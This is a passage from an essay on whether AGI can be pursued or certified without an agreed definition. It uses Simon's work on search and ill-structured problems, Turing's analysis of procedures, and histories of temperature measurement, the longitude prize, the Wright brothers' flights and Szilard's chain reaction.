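The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum raised a more general objection, as Jha reports in *Michael Polanyi's Integrative Philosophy* (1995). He asked how Polanyi's account separates a genuine scientific discovery from a merely plausible one. This difficulty seems serious, because a mistaken hunch can feel as compelling as a correct one. Polanyi himself said that a problem is good only if the intimation behind it is true. A scientist needs some way to find that out other than how compelling the intimation feels.

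Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argued that the paradox can be refuted without appealing to tacit knowledge. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, agreed, and in *Discussion* (1976) he identified the mistake as the premise that "if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem". To know what she is looking for, a searcher needs a way to test candidates, but not a way to find one that will pass.

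A person can know exactly what she is looking for and still have to search for it. Suppose she wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. If a friend suggests 83 and 97, she can check the suggestion with one multiplication. Without the friend, she could divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, but 22 of them would fail before she reached 83.

She might also have noticed that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A better method makes the search much shorter, but it doesn't change what counts as an answer.

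Computer scientists call this method generate-and-test. The searcher needs a source of candidates, which solves Meno's problem of how to start, and a test for success, which solves his problem of how to recognize the answer. The source must include the answer. The side of the slave boy's square is the square root of 8, about 2.83 feet, which no fraction equals exactly. If he had kept trying fractions of a foot, he could have tested each one correctly and never found it.

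### Knowing when one is getting closer

A success test may be of little practical use if there are too many candidates. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 possible settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would go through about half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities on average, or 5 × 10¹⁹. At one a second, that would take more than 1.5 trillion years.

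Now suppose the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. The thief can turn one dial until she hears the click, leave it there and move on to the next. She needs about 50 tries for each dial, or 500 altogether, which takes less than nine minutes at the same speed. The combination is no easier to describe than before, and the success test is still whether the door opens, but she now has a progress measure.

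The arithmetic in the previous example gives no such clicks. Dividing 8,051 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing it by 79 leaves 72, yet 79 is the last prime before the answer and 7 is far from it. Someone who took small remainders as a sign of progress would search in the wrong place.

A safe could mislead the thief in the same way. If one dial had a worn notch and clicked at 40 when its correct setting was 73, she would set all ten dials in about 500 tries and the door would stay shut. She would learn that something was wrong by trying the door, but if she had only the clicks to go by, she would think she had finished. For AI researchers, rising test scores are the clicks, and if Chollet is right, skill at chess was a false one. But they have no door to try, because there is no final test for AGI that everyone accepts.

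Simon also described a kind of search in which nobody has a goal. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he stops to answer the telephone before finishing. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, then keeps combining the results into larger units, ten at a time, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Simon thought evolution was fast enough to produce complex organisms because it builds on stable intermediate forms, as Hora does. The combinations that last become the material for larger ones, so the process does not need the finished organism as a goal.

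Human intelligence evolved before anyone could define it, through a process with no test for whether it had been achieved. This is good evidence that intelligence can arise without a definition. It is weaker evidence about how people should pursue AGI, because evolution took billions of years and was not aimed at intelligence in particular. Nothing in the process marked when general intelligence had arrived, either.

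### When the success test is incomplete

A thief cracking a safe knows what an open one looks like, but many people start work on problems without a complete test for success. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any solution, along with a mechanical process for applying it. The others are that the solver can represent every situation, move and piece of knowledge that might come up, can predict exactly what her actions will do, and can do all this with a practicable amount of computing. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. For AGI, the most important missing feature is a complete test for success, which people have to work out as they search.

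Simon's main example was an architect who wants to design an original house. Her client has told her his budget and roughly how many rooms he needs. She has no definite test for whether a design is right. She can't list every possibility in advance either, since people have built houses from materials as unlikely as ice.

She makes progress by dividing the work into parts. When she comes to the heating, she remembers, or looks up, that it must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. She now has a small problem with a clear test, although she still has no complete test for the house. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships. Senior officers described in general terms the speed, armour and guns they wanted, and some fourteen departments then added their own requirements. Where the requirements clashed, the departments met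 and agreed on compromises.

This fairly describes how people can pursue a goal while still defining it, but the method has drawbacks that Simon acknowledged. A late decision can break a requirement that the design met earlier without the architect noticing, and some sensible requirements may never occur to her. An architect who begins with the front of the house will end up with a different building from one who begins with the rooms, so her final idea of a good house depends partly on the order in which she designs it. She may also drop whatever requirements her design fails and call the result a success.

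Simon went further and denied any real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. He argued that even chess is ill-structured over a whole game, because no player can calculate every line of play to its end. A program has to choose moves by an approximate score, and its opponent's replies keep changing the problem. This is true of choosing moves, but chess has a complete test for success, checkmate, which the architect lacks. The boundary is therefore clearer than Simon allowed in the respect that matters for AGI.

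An incomplete test can still be demanding. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (1978) asked how far a problem is determined by its constraints, the conditions that a satisfactory solution must meet. He later treated a problem as the constraints on its solution plus a demand that someone find that solution. On this account, a scientist who has a problem already has a partial description of the answer. This removes Meno's paradox, because she knows something about what she seeks without already having it.

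Nickles's case was the radiation inside a closed, evenly heated oven, which physicists studied from 1859 to 1900. Gustav Kirchhoff showed at the start that the strength of the radiation at each wavelength depends only on the temperature, whatever the oven is made of. So there had to be a single formula for it, but nobody knew what it was. Physicists gradually discovered constraints on the formula. Doubling the temperature had to multiply the total energy by 16 and halve the wavelength at which the radiation was strongest. Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula in 1896 that met both conditions, but new measurements at long wavelengths ruled it out in 1900. Max Planck then found one that fitted those measurements as well.

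Nobody in 1859 could have written a complete test for the formula, but physicists could reject Wien's and accept Planck's without disagreeing about what they had been looking for. They later realised that Planck's formula also implied that matter and radiation exchange energy in separate packets, which none of the constraints had specified.

The oven problem had a fixed answer for physicists to find, but many practical goals don't have one. Elliott (2019), in *Research Problems*, notes that classical accounts of scientific problems concentrate on intellectual problems, often ones that arise from theories, although scientists have long worked on practical problems too. AGI is at least partly a practical goal. Measurements of an oven refuted Wien's formula regardless of what he wanted, but some of the constraints on AGI depend on what people want the term to cover.

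Poverty and street crime are extreme cases. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, called such problems "wicked" in 1973. A mathematician knows when she has solved an equation, but a city official trying to reduce poverty always has something more to do. She stops because she runs out of money, time or patience, or because she decides the result is good enough. People also disagree about what the problem is. Someone who blames poverty on poor schools and someone who blames it on low wages will not agree on what would count as solving it.

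### Is AGI a problem of this kind?

There is a good case that AGI is an ill-structured problem like the architect's. Researchers began with a rough contrast between broad and narrow machines and have learned more about that contrast from their attempts. Few people would now propose skill at chess as a test of general intelligence, just as an architect who has seen a scale model may drop an idea that looked sensible on paper. If so, a changing definition is a sign that researchers are making progress.

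A supporter of the definition-first view can reply that AGI is ill-structured only because people haven't done the work of specifying it. Anyone can adopt the definition in OpenAI's charter or *A Definition of AGI*, fill in the missing details and turn them into a test for success. An engineering team may benefit from working this way. But the test would show only whether a machine met that definition, and people who preferred a different definition would be no closer to agreeing that the machine was AGI.

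Simon's examples also end with someone's approval, which the search for AGI may not. The client accepts the house or asks for changes, and the navy's Board approves the final design of the ship. Their approval doesn't prove that the designs are good, but it settles whether the work is finished. Nobody has comparable authority over AGI. A company can decide that its own machine is good enough, but this is a decision about when to stop, of the kind Rittel and Webber described, and outsiders have no reason to treat it as proof of AGI.

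The search for AGI has at least one possible ending that everyone should recognise, which is a machine that outdoes every living person at everything. Reducing poverty, by contrast, has no obvious point beyond which it would be unreasonable to ask for more. It therefore seems too pessimistic to conclude that AGI is a wicked problem and that people will keep changing the test for ever. But a machine could fall well short of outdoing everyone and still be extremely useful or dangerous, and people would have to decide what to call it without an agreed test.

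The comparison with the architect therefore helps more with pursuing AGI than with certifying it.

### Why "no" needs more definition than "yes"

How much definition a person needs also depends on what she is trying to show. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Someone who doubts this can check even numbers one by one, each in a finite number of steps, and a single exception would prove her right. But if there are no exceptions, she can never establish that by searching, because there will always be more numbers to check. Proving it would take an argument that covers every even number at once.

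Similarly, mathematicians used algorithms for more than two thousand years without an exact definition of what an algorithm was. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a person can follow without any ingenuity. Euclid, for example, described one for finding the largest number that divides two others.

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that could decide whether any statement in a standard language of logic was true purely as a matter of logic. A positive answer would have required only a procedure that mathematicians could follow and a proof that it always gave the right result. Mathematicians already had such a procedure for the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". They listed every combination of true and false for the parts of a statement (eight combinations for three parts) and checked whether the whole statement was true in all of them. They could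 recognize this as a procedure without a general theory of procedures.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure could do what Hilbert wanted. Their proofs had to cover every possible procedure, including those nobody had thought of yet, so each needed a definition of a procedure rather than a few examples.

Turing got his definition by considering what a person does when she calculates with pencil and squared paper. She uses a limited number of different symbols and can take in only a limited number of squares at a time. Her next step depends on the symbols she sees and her state of mind, and Turing argued that the number of relevant states is limited too. A simple machine can carry out any calculation of this sort. Turing then proved that no such machine can do what Hilbert had asked.

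A later and simpler version of the argument concerns whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a checking program always answered this question correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that gives the checker a copy of its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Turing proved a closely related result and showed how to translate questions about a machine's behaviour into Hilbert's language of logic, which meant that Hilbert's procedure would have had to answer questions that no machine can answer.

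This proves something only about Turing machines. To conclude that no procedure of any kind will work, one also has to accept that these machines can carry out every procedure. So mathematicians needed not only an exact definition but also reason to believe that it captured what they meant by a procedure. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, had not been persuaded by Church's definition, but he found Turing's analysis convincing. It also helped that the two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same calculations.

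The same reasoning applies to critics who claim that AGI is impossible. Their claim covers every machine that could ever count as AGI, so a list of existing systems' failures cannot prove it. They could prove it without a complete definition by identifying one thing that any AGI would have to have and showing that no machine can have it. But if other people don't accept that AGI requires that thing, the proof will not apply to what they mean by AGI.

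A person who claims only that AGI has not arrived yet has an easier task and doesn't need a definition of AGI. There are a limited number of existing systems, and she can rule out each one, such as a pocket calculator, by pointing to something it cannot do that everybody regards as essential.

The claim that a particular machine is AGI resembles a positive answer to Hilbert's question. A definition would add little if nearly everyone who examined the machine agreed that it was as broadly intelligent as a human. If they disagreed, anyone claiming it was AGI would have to explain what was sufficient for AGI and persuade the others to accept that standard, which would mean doing most of the work of defining AGI.

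Disagreement is more likely here than in logic, because "as broad as a human's" refers to a range of abilities. A mathematician can prove that a procedure works for every statement, but people who examine a machine can try it only on some tasks and have to guess about the rest. If they have agreed on the range of tasks, a critic can refute the claim by finding an important task in that range that the machine cannot do. Without that agreement, the critic can always ask for one more task, and the machine's supporters can always reply that it doesn't count.

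## What do temperature, longitude and flight show?

Physicists learned to measure temperature before they could say what it was. The British Parliament set a numerical test for finding longitude at sea before anyone knew how to pass it, and the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without an agreed definition of flying. Both sides in the dispute over AGI can cite these cases, since only longitude had an exact test from the start. Because all three searches succeeded, they can show how a vague goal becomes clear but not how often that happens.

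### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

To check a mercury thermometer, a physicist has to know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. She could plot the mercury's volume against the true temperature, but only if she already had a thermometer she trusted. A theory of heat might also give her the answer, but nobody can test such a theory without thermometers. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, says in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that this circle left him completely stuck until he found the way out that physicists had taken.

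People first judged temperature by feeling hot and cold. Then they made thermoscopes, unmarked glass tubes in which liquid rose when things felt warmer. They trusted thermoscopes because the readings agreed with their senses, and then used them to correct their senses. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermoscope in that water gives only one reading.

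A thermoscope shows that one thing is hotter than another, but not by how much. To add numbers, instrument makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book of the same name, lists dozens of attempts. An Italian academy used the most severe winter cold and the greatest summer heat. Isaac Newton chose melting snow and the heat of blood. Others tried melting butter or the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and in about 1727 John Fowler used the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. A thermoscope was enough to rule out the worst of these, because its liquid would stand higher in one summer than in another.

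Water's boiling point, which seemed a much better choice, was less fixed than people had assumed. Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water bubble too early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out. At normal pressure the purified water did not boil until 112.2°C. By 1869 another experimenter had heated liquid water to 200°C. Boiling still worked as a fixed point in practice, because ordinary water contains air and ordinary vessels are slightly rough. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water, which was steadier. A century later John Aitken found that steam was steady only because the air usually has dust in it. Thermometer makers had been relying on dissolved air, rough vessels and dust without thinking to specify them.

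Thermometers that match at two fixed points can give different readings between them. Suppose a maker marks the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into equal steps. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26.

De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts of freezing and boiling water to mix to 40 on his scale, halfway between freezing at 0 and boiling at 80. Mercury came closest with 38.6, while alcohol gave 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc favored mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or nearly boiling. John Dalton argued from his own theory of heat that the mixtures were hotter than De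 Luc supposed, and René-Just Haüy argued from another theory that they were cooler, but neither could prove it without a thermometer that the others would trust.

### Regnault, Kelvin and repeated correction

The French physicist Victor Regnault made more progress in the 1840s with a weaker requirement. According to NYU, he asked only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. A body cannot have two temperatures at once, so if two mercury thermometers differ in the same bath, at least one is wrong. We can know this without a theory of heat. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When Regnault's air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers passed, since two containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C up to about 340°C.

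Regnault's test could reject a type of thermometer but could not prove any type right. As NYU points out, he never showed that air expands evenly with temperature. Two types might also have passed the test and still disagreed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that he could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

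The physicist Ernst Mach thought there was no fact for Regnault to be right about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, Mach held that no fluid expands more evenly than another until people choose one as the standard, because that choice defines "evenly". His view explains the circle well, but it explains less well why physicists kept replacing their standards for empirical reasons and regarded the new ones as more accurate.

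William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He had studied steam with Regnault in Paris in 1845, as Lindley (2004), in *Degrees Kelvin*, recounts, and he found what he wanted in the theory of an ideal engine. The engine takes in heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and gives out the rest to a cold body. In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of the two bodies' temperatures as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

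T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hot body's temperature is four-thirds of the cold body's, whatever the engine contains.

Nobody could apply this definition directly, because the ideal engine has no friction and passes heat only between bodies at the same temperature. Thomson turned to gases instead, because a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would in theory give the absolute temperature exactly. He and James Joule measured how far real gases differ from an ideal one by letting them flow through a narrow opening, which leaves the temperature of an ideal gas unchanged but should cool a real one slightly. By the figures in NYU's notes, the air thermometer was off by about 0.04 of a degree at 40°C and 0.4 at 300°C.

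Even this correction was circular, because its formula includes the absolute temperature, which is what the physicist wants to find. In 1887, Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier used the air thermometer's reading in place of the absolute temperature, on the grounds that it was nearly right. A physicist can use the result to correct the reading, put the corrected reading into the formula, and repeat. If the corrections keep getting smaller, the readings converge.

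Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. People begin with an imperfect standard because they have nothing better, use it to learn about the world, and then use what they learn to improve the standard. He took the idea from mathematics. In one of Plato's dialogues, a slave boy tries to find the side of a square with an area of 8 and wrongly answers 3. He could have divided 8 by 3 to get 2.667, then averaged 3 and 2.667 to get 2.833. Repeating this with 2.833 gives 2.8284, which is correct to four decimal places.

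Unlike the physicists, the boy could have used the same rule at every step and checked his answer by squaring it. Chang admits that science has no such rule, and that he has left it vague how people get from one stage to the next. The process can also fail. He calls alchemy "a glorious dead end" because it led to many good things but its starting point, making gold or a medicine for eternal life, turned out to be unproductive. When iteration succeeds, he claims only that it produces something stable enough to build on, without insisting that this is the absolute truth.

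The history of temperature is strong evidence that people can pursue and measure something before they can define it precisely. Thomson's definition came about 250 years after the first thermoscopes and depended on physics done with cruder instruments. But this history offers little guidance on certifying that AGI has been achieved, because nobody had to decide exactly when physicists had succeeded in measuring temperature.

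### A prize with a number in it

Navigators in 1714 could find their latitude but not their longitude, which is their position east or west. Everyone knew what longitude was, so Parliament could specify how accurately a method had to find it. The Longitude Act, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* reproduces in part, offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree (60 geographical miles), £15,000 for 40 miles and £20,000 for 30 miles.

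*The Longitude Reward* explains that a group of officials and experts, called the Commissioners, judged the entries. An inventor would get half of the money once most of them agreed that the method worked up to 80 miles from shore. The other half depended on a voyage to the West Indies. The Commissioners could also pay what they thought fit for a useful method that missed these targets.

Astronomers already knew how to calculate longitude from time. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if it is noon on the ship and 3 p.m. in Greenwich, the ship is 45 degrees west of Greenwich. The navigator can find noon from the sun but also needs to know the time in Greenwich. The top prize required knowing that time to within two minutes after a six-week voyage, as Royal Museums Greenwich notes.

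One option was to carry a clock that kept Greenwich time, and another was to work out that time from the Moon. *Royal Observatory & history of astronomy* describes the lunar-distance method, in which the navigator measures the Moon's position relative to bright stars and uses tables to find the time at Greenwich. In 1714 nobody could build a good enough clock or predict the Moon's motion accurately enough. Jupiter's moons were another possible clock, but they were hard to observe from a moving deck. The Act did not favour any of these methods.

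John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, chose the clock. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, he aimed for an error of less than three seconds a day. Over 40 days, three seconds a day adds up to two minutes, so the Act had in effect set him a target he could work towards in his workshop. On a voyage back from Lisbon in 1736, he correctly told the ship's officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. The Commissioners gave him £500, and by 1760 his grants had reached £4,000. He spent 19 years on his third clock, but instead entered a large watch, now known as H4, that ticked five times a second.

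### Did the watch pass?

Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. According to *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica*, it could be wrong by no more than 1 minute 54 seconds after 81 days. Historians usually put its error at 5.1 seconds. Ocean Navigator objects that there is no good evidence for this figure, since it depends on what people then believed Jamaica's longitude to be. The Commissioners faced a version of the thermometer problem, because they could check one way of finding longitude only by trusting another. They decided the trial was insufficient.

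For the next trial, to Barbados in 1764, they sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to find the island's longitude from Jupiter's moons. H4's error was about 39 seconds, or just under 10 miles (the Naval Historical Society of Australia gives 38.4 seconds and 9.6 miles). The astronomers' longitude for Barbados was 8.77 miles out by modern measurements, according to *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies*. Even if the two errors had added up, the total would have been less than 19 miles, far enough within the limit of 30 that a rough check was sufficient.

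Everyone then agreed that the watch had kept time within the limits for the top prize, but the argument got worse. According to a historian's account on OUPblog, the Act required a method "Practicable and Useful at Sea" but tested it with a single voyage. The Commissioners doubted that one good voyage could show that a method was practicable, since H4 might have been lucky, or might have been a masterpiece that no other maker could copy at a reasonable price. They recommended paying Harrison £10,000 once he had explained how the watch worked, and the rest once other makers could produce similar ones. The Harrisons replied that they had already met the terms and that the Commissioners were changing the rules. In May 1765 Parliament made the Commissioners' conditions law.

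Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude*, describe a dispute about adequate testing, disclosure and whether others could replicate the watch, with accusations of self-interest. Maskelyne was an awkward judge because he was a leading advocate of the lunar method. As Astronomer Royal he tested H4 again at Greenwich from 1766, and reported that it gained nearly 20 seconds a day. Over six weeks that adds up to about 14 minutes, roughly seven times the error the Act allowed. But a watch that gains exactly 20 seconds every day can still be used to find longitude accurately, because the navigator can subtract the gain. A two-minute limit does not settle whether a judge should allow this correction, or how steady the gain has to be. Maskelyne suspected that taking the watch apart had changed its rate. Harrison attacked his report in a pamphlet, *Remarks on a Pamphlet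 Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, and in 1773 Parliament paid Harrison £8,750 directly.

Harrison seems to have had the better case on the wording of the test, and the Commissioners on its purpose. His design never went into regular production. Ships eventually carried chronometers that worked quite differently, built by other makers, including John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw. So a watch could pass the numerical test while most navigators still had no practical way to find their longitude.

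Longitude is the best of the three cases for the definition-first view, because Harrison had a number to aim at for decades and could tell how far he was from it. Having the number did not prevent a dispute over whether he had won, but it narrowed the dispute. Nobody had to argue about what longitude was, or about whether an error of ten miles was within the thirty-mile limit.

### What the Wrights measured

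Wilbur and Orville Wright had no such target. In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur divided the problem of flight into building wings that would hold a machine up, powering it, and balancing and steering it in the air. He thought balance and steering were the main obstacle. Like Simon's architect, the brothers could work on each part without a complete test for the whole.

They soon found that they were getting much less lift than they expected. Engineers calculated lift with a formula:

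L = k × S × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, S the area of the wing in square feet and V its speed through the air in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and k is a constant that is the same for all wings. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k, but the brothers' measurements pointed to about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the old value gives 300 pounds of lift and the new one 198. Only the old value gives enough lift to fly a glider and pilot weighing 240 pounds together.

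The published values of C were also unreliable for the brothers' purposes, so in late 1901 they built a wind tunnel and compared up to 200 small model wings. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, and then added an engine.

| Date | Distance | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|
| October 1902 (glider) | 622 feet | 26 seconds |
| 17 December 1903, first flight | 120 feet | 12 seconds |
| 17 December 1903, fourth flight | 852 feet | 59 seconds |
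| November 1904 | about 2¾ miles | about 5 minutes |
| 5 October 1905 | about 24 miles | about 39 minutes |

Sohl-Dickstein's imaginary flying machine has nearly the same record. The Wright brothers could tell that a flight of 852 feet was better than one of 120 feet without defining flight.

Even so, judging by distance alone could mislead, because it would have put Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, well ahead of the Wrights. In 1896 he launched a steam-powered model that flew about 3,300 feet, nearly four times as far as the Wrights' best flight of 1903. But nobody was controlling the model, and his full-sized version, the Aerodrome, crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903 with its pilot on board. The second crash was nine days before the Wrights flew. They had spent years learning to control a glider, which added much less to their distances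 at first but turned out to matter more.

### Who flew first?

We do need a definition to say who flew first. Clément Ader's steam-powered aircraft left the ground in France in 1890 and covered about 50 metres, without much control. Otto Lilienthal made around 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s, with some control and no engine. In 1901 the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont steered a powered airship round the Eiffel Tower, but it relied on gas for lift. The Wrights are usually credited with the first controlled, sustained and powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine with a person on board. Anyone who drops one of these conditions can argue that somebody else flew first.

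Orville described the achievement in similar terms in 1913. The machine had carried a man, raised itself by its own power, flown forward without losing speed and landed at a point as high as where it started. These conditions are sensible because they exclude a glide down a hill and a hop that depends on speed gained on the ground. But he published them ten years after the flight, when he already knew what the machine had done.

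The Smithsonian defined the achievement differently. In 1914 it let Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft maker who was fighting the Wrights over their patent, rebuild Langley's Aerodrome. Curtiss altered the wings, the bracing and much else, and the machine then made some short hops from a lake in New York State. The Smithsonian exhibited it as the first man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight". The word "capable" allowed the museum to claim priority for a machine that had never flown in the form Langley built. Orville objected that Curtiss had flown a different machine, and in 1928 he sent the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane to a museum in London.

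The Smithsonian listed Curtiss's changes and withdrew its claim in 1942. It got the Wrights' aeroplane in 1948 under a contract that forbids it to say that any earlier aircraft could carry a man in controlled flight under its own power. The Wrights' claim is a good one, but because of this contract the museum is not the best source for it.

Many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont with the first aeroplane flight. In November 1906 he flew 220 metres near Paris in front of official observers. His supporters point out that his aeroplane took off on wheels. The Wrights started from a rail in 1903, into a wind of more than 20 miles per hour, and from 1904 they usually used a falling weight to gain speed. These differences are real, but it is hard to see why an aircraft needs wheels to count as flying, and the Wrights had made a 24-mile flight a year earlier. Doubts about their evidence were more reasonable,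 because the brothers had avoided publicity while they looked for buyers, and few people in Europe had reason to believe their figures.

Wilbur Wright ended most of these doubts in August 1908 by flying circles over a racecourse near Le Mans. The flights proved that the Wrights could fly but left open who had flown first. Sohl-Dickstein is right that the definition of flying made little difference to engineers after that. But the uncertainty had lasted almost five years, during which governments had to decide whether the Wrights had anything worth buying.

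### How "good flying qualities" became a specification

The US Army wrote a test for aeroplanes in December 1907, four years after the first powered flights. The machine had to carry two people, fly at 40 miles per hour and stay up for an hour. A judge with a watch and a measured course could check all of this, and the Wrights passed in 1909. The Army also required the machine to be "at all times under perfect control and equilibrium", but gave no way to measure that.

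In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian at Stanford, described how American engineers spent the next few decades replacing such phrases with numbers. Pilots could tell that some aircraft were easy to fly and others were tiring or dangerous. Designers needed to know which measurable features made the difference, but at first they were not sure what to measure.

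In 1919 Edward Warner and Frederick Norton began measuring how a pilot had to move the controls, and how hard, at different speeds. In the 1930s Warner drew up numerical requirements for a new airliner. One limited the slow rise and fall that an aircraft can go through over half a minute or so after a disturbance. Warner's choice was reasonable because theorists had studied this motion carefully, but engineers at the government's aeronautics laboratory found no connection between it and pilots' opinions. The requirement was a waste of effort because the motion was so slow that pilots corrected it almost without noticing.

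Pilots cared much more about how hard they had to pull on the stick to turn or climb more sharply. Too heavy a pull made the aircraft exhausting to fly, while too light a pull meant a pilot could overstress the wings by accident. The engineer Robert Gilruth turned this into a requirement for the stick force per extra unit of acceleration, which he included in a general list of requirements in the early 1940s. The Army and Navy then issued their own specifications.

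Engineers could write an exact test for whether an aeroplane stayed up for an hour. It took them much longer to write one for whether it flew well. They did it by asking pilots for opinions, measuring aircraft, and revising their list of requirements when the opinions and measurements did not match. A full specification written in 1907 would probably have contained the wrong numbers.

### How far the comparison with AGI goes

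Temperature is a fairer comparison for AGI than distance flown. The Wrights already had feet and seconds, but physicists had to create both the unit of temperature and the instrument, so lacking a unit at the start does not rule out measuring AGI. But temperature turned out to be a quantity, and intelligence may not be one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Michell argues that psychologists have never seriously tested whether the attributes they study have the structure of quantities, and have adopted a loose idea of measurement that hides the problem. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that psychologists do test this indirectly. They use statistical models that treat an ability as a quantity to predict how people will answer questions of varying difficulty, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

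Another possibility is that general intelligence is what the philosopher Otto Neurath called a "Ballung" concept, one with fuzzy edges that shift with the context. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt give poverty as an example, and argue that measuring such a concept on a single scale loses part of its meaning. Regnault's method would then not work for AGI. He could treat disagreement between two thermometers as a fault because a body has only one temperature. If two tests of general intelligence rank the same machines differently, there may be nothing wrong with either test. One might measure the range of a machine's skills and the other how fast it learns new ones, with no fact about which ranking is correct. Researchers could still measure and report each separately, but someone would have to decide what combination counts as AGI.

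Flying qualities may be the closest of these cases to AGI. They began as a matter of opinion, had several dimensions and became measurable through long experience with working machines. But pilots broadly agreed about which aircraft flew well, so engineers could check their measurements against fairly steady opinions. People who use the same AI system agree much less about whether it is generally intelligent. The engineers also wanted requirements for building better aircraft, and never had to announce when aircraft had achieved good flying qualities.

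Psychiatrists, who have no thermometer for mental illness, raised a similar worry with Chang. Each edition of their diagnostic manual changed the categories, and they asked whether this meant that they were not talking about anything real. He told them that changing the categories is acceptable if each version builds on the last and corrects it. Definitions of AGI can meet that standard too. Dropping chess as a sign of general intelligence met it, because people had learned something from the chess programs, but changing a definition only because a machine has just passed or failed it does not.

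## Is it reasonable to pursue AGI without a definition or a known route?

When the Wright brothers started work, nobody knew how to build an aeroplane. People who defend the pursuit of AGI often point to cases like this when critics object that nobody knows how to build AGI either. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have reached many goals that had no known route at the start.
2. So the lack of a known route does not show that a goal is out of reach.
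3. Nobody knows a route to AGI, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

Some researchers would reject the last premise because they think either that training larger versions of present systems is a route to AGI or that AGI is impossible. If the premise is true, our ignorance of a route does not prove AGI impossible. But the premises don't show that the pursuit will probably succeed. They also don't show that it is reasonable, because they leave out what the attempt would require, what success would be worth and what else people could do with their time.

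### Moonshine, gold and perpetual motion

People often cite atomic power as an example of a route that appeared unexpectedly. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons for saying so. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. A hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it produced.

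Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read about the speech in The Times. He later said that it annoyed him, and that while crossing a street soon afterwards he saw a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one reaction would lead to two, two to four, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about as many neutrons as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

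Szilard did not know which element would do this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and spent years looking for one without success. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, to which he had assigned the patent, that there was no longer any point in maintaining it. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium, and in 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction.

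Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but he mistakenly treated them as the only ones. Still, for five years Szilard's search looked no different from a hopeless one, and a sensible observer in November 1938 might well have sided with Rutherford.

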